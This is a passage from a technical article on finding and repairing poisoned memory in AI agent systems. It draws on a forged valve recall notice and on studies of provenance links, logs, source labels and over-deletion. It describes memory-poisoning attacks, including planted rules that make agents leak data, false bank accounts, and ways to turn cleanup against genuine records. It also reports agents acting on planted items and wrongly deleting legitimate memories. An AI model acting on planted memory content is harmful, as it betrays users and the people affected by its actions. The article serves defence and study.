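Graphiti's low figures are not much of a safeguard. Its software discarded 88% of the decisions, and a company that wants its agents to remember their work would see that as a fault and store the decisions directly. The experiment covered one memory system and used outdated policies instead of forgeries. But removing the forged valve notice has the same effect as the filter, and it would also leave the analyst's conclusion untouched.

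### Records of dependence

To find that conclusion, the company needs a record that links it to the forged notice. With complete records, it could work through the valve case like this:

| Item | Made from | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst's finding that the recall is over | The forged notice | Withdraw it and repeat the analysis |
| Second analyst's finding that the recall is over | The forged notice | Withdraw it and repeat the analysis |
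| Second analyst's count of Model K valves on site | The company's inventory | Keep it |
| Writer's report | Both findings and the count | Withdraw it and rewrite it |
| Order to put the valves back into service | The report | Cancel it, or alert a person if someone has acted on it |

The link should include a digest of the text the analyst read. An address alone would be misleading, because after the repair the regulator's address leads to the true notice.

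*From Agent Traces to Trust* separates what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Repair therefore requires records of influence to find the items that might be contaminated, and records of support to decide which of those can stay.

The right action also depends on the type of item. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that revokes beliefs derived from a retracted record and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them from sound sources. The system marks reversible actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones. It cannot repair an item if nobody recorded that the item depended on the retracted record.

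Even small gaps in the records cause a repair to miss many affected items. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links between items, 17.7% of the affected items remained readable after the repair. Deleting 5% left 61.8% readable. A missing link hides everything further down the chain, and the figures are close to what we would expect if finding each item required about 19 intact links (1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17.4% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62.3%). The chains in the valve case are much shorter, but those in a long-lived agent memory may not be.

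### What the logs can reveal

Investigators can look for these links in the log of each agent's tool calls. Leong (2026) tested such logs in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, using attacks that planted a rule in an agent's memory that later made the agent send information to an outsider. In all 289 successful attacks where the agent could obtain the rule only through a logged tool call, the log showed a memory read before the information left. When the surrounding software put the planted text into the agent's context automatically, the log showed no retrieval of it.

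Even a complete log doesn't reliably signal an attack, because honest agents also read their memory before sending email. This pattern appeared in 24.7 to 57.6% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms based on it would be correct. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter for attacks.

The checker has already found the false entry, so for repair the company only needs to know who read it, and the pattern does not have to identify an attack. The cache software should therefore log every read, including automatic reads, which an agent's own log may omit. Leong notes that existing monitoring standards provide for this.

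### How well repair works

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repair on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They gave each method the identity of the faulty memories in advance, much as the checker would identify the false notice for the company. Their own method follows the recorded links from the faulty memory, keeps any step with independent support, and reruns only the affected steps that the answer depends on.

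| Method | Correct answer after repair | Wrong again when asked later | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.05 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.03 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.80 |
| Follow the recorded links | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.70 |
| Follow the links, but rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.01 |

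The third column covers only the cases each method repaired. Following the links gave the most correct answers, but more than a quarter of those answers were wrong again when the agent got the same question with its repaired memory. Rerunning nearly everything made the repairs last longer but used about four times the resources, which is probably worthwhile for a safety recall.

The benchmark barely tested the hardest part of the valve case, which is removing conclusions that agents have stored. Of 143 stored memories that might have needed removal, 141 counted as independently supported, and the method quarantined none. Its test of support is also lenient, because a single unaffected source is enough even if it supports only part of a claim. If the analyst had also cited a genuine page for the valve's model number, the method could have kept the finding that the recall was over.

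*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) offers a stricter test for a finished repair. Every conclusion still in use must either be independent of the false premise or have been worked out again from evidence that excludes it. The analyst's finding would fail until someone repeated the analysis from the real notice.

Sometimes it is simpler to discard stored conclusions and read the source again. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) found that rereading current records cost less than every method of maintaining a memory when the records were short, like recall notices. The study did not cover attacks. Rereading also cannot undo actions that people or machines have already taken. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that rollback is the rarest capability in such systems, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

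### What source labels cost

Labeling each memory with its source is simpler than recording a full chain of links. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports that such a label was the most useful aid in recovering a poisoned store. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of labels.

In that November 2026 study, six models worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, such as paying invoices. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, for example a false bank account. In one condition, the models saw a label on each memory. In another, software also enforced the labels with rules modelled mainly on Louck's, so an untrusted memory could not trigger an action until the user confirmed it.

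| Planted items that later caused a wrong action | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of such requests, the figure rose to 15%.

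With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user from 89–100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The tasks relied on 15 legitimate outside facts, and each required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it, so 15 of the 105 requests (14%) involved the user. Labels without enforcement were worse for the three most cautious models, which completed 70–75% of requests alone, because the memory merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and marked the result untrusted, which led the models to ask the same questions again.

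The burden would be greater for the valve system, because research agents take nearly all their facts from outside. Its users may also know less than Motwani's simulated user, who always had the right answer when an agent asked. To confirm that the recall is over, a maintenance manager would have to look at the regulator's page, which is the checker's job.

Labels made the clearest difference to repair. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had contained a planted item. Afterward, 67 to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved remained in memory without labels, and none remained with labels. The labels covered everything an agent wrote after reading an outside document in the same session, so the retraction would also have removed some legitimate memories, but Motwani did not measure how many.

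A valve label would need to name both the retriever and the claimed source. If it named only the claimed source, here the regulator, retracting everything from that source would remove genuine notices but leave in place the retriever's forgeries under other addresses.

### The harm of overreaction

Repair can remove too much. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents with poisoned memories a general request to clean them up. The agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the legitimate memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter on new memories rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty and therefore free of poison.

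An attacker who wants the genuine recall notice out of the cache could exploit this tendency. A compromised retriever could file the notice with one false sentence added. The checker would report a mismatch, and a system that deletes every mismatched entry would leave the analysts with no recall notice. An attacker who controls the checker's network route could also make honest entries fail until the company suspends an honest retriever. Motwani cites related work by Xiao in which planted warnings made agents withhold legitimate actions, and instructions to be cautious made the problem worse.

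The cache can limit the damage by showing readers that it has withheld an entry and why, and by supplying the source's current text once a third fetch has confirmed it. The company should also require that third fetch before it suspends a retriever for more than a short time.

Shen and colleagues learned a similar lesson from a guard they built to remove outdated records. When two conflicting records had no dates, an early version used their order in the search results to decide which was newer. On one memory system, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100%. The later version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it cannot tell which is newer. It also stops withholding conflicting records once it has withheld 60% of the results, because Shen and colleagues reasoned that the guard is then more likely to be wrong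 than the store.

A similar limit on the valve checker would protect genuine entries from a faulty or hijacked checker. It would also leave some forged entries in use if the retriever had falsified most of the cache, so a person should decide what to do when the limit is reached.
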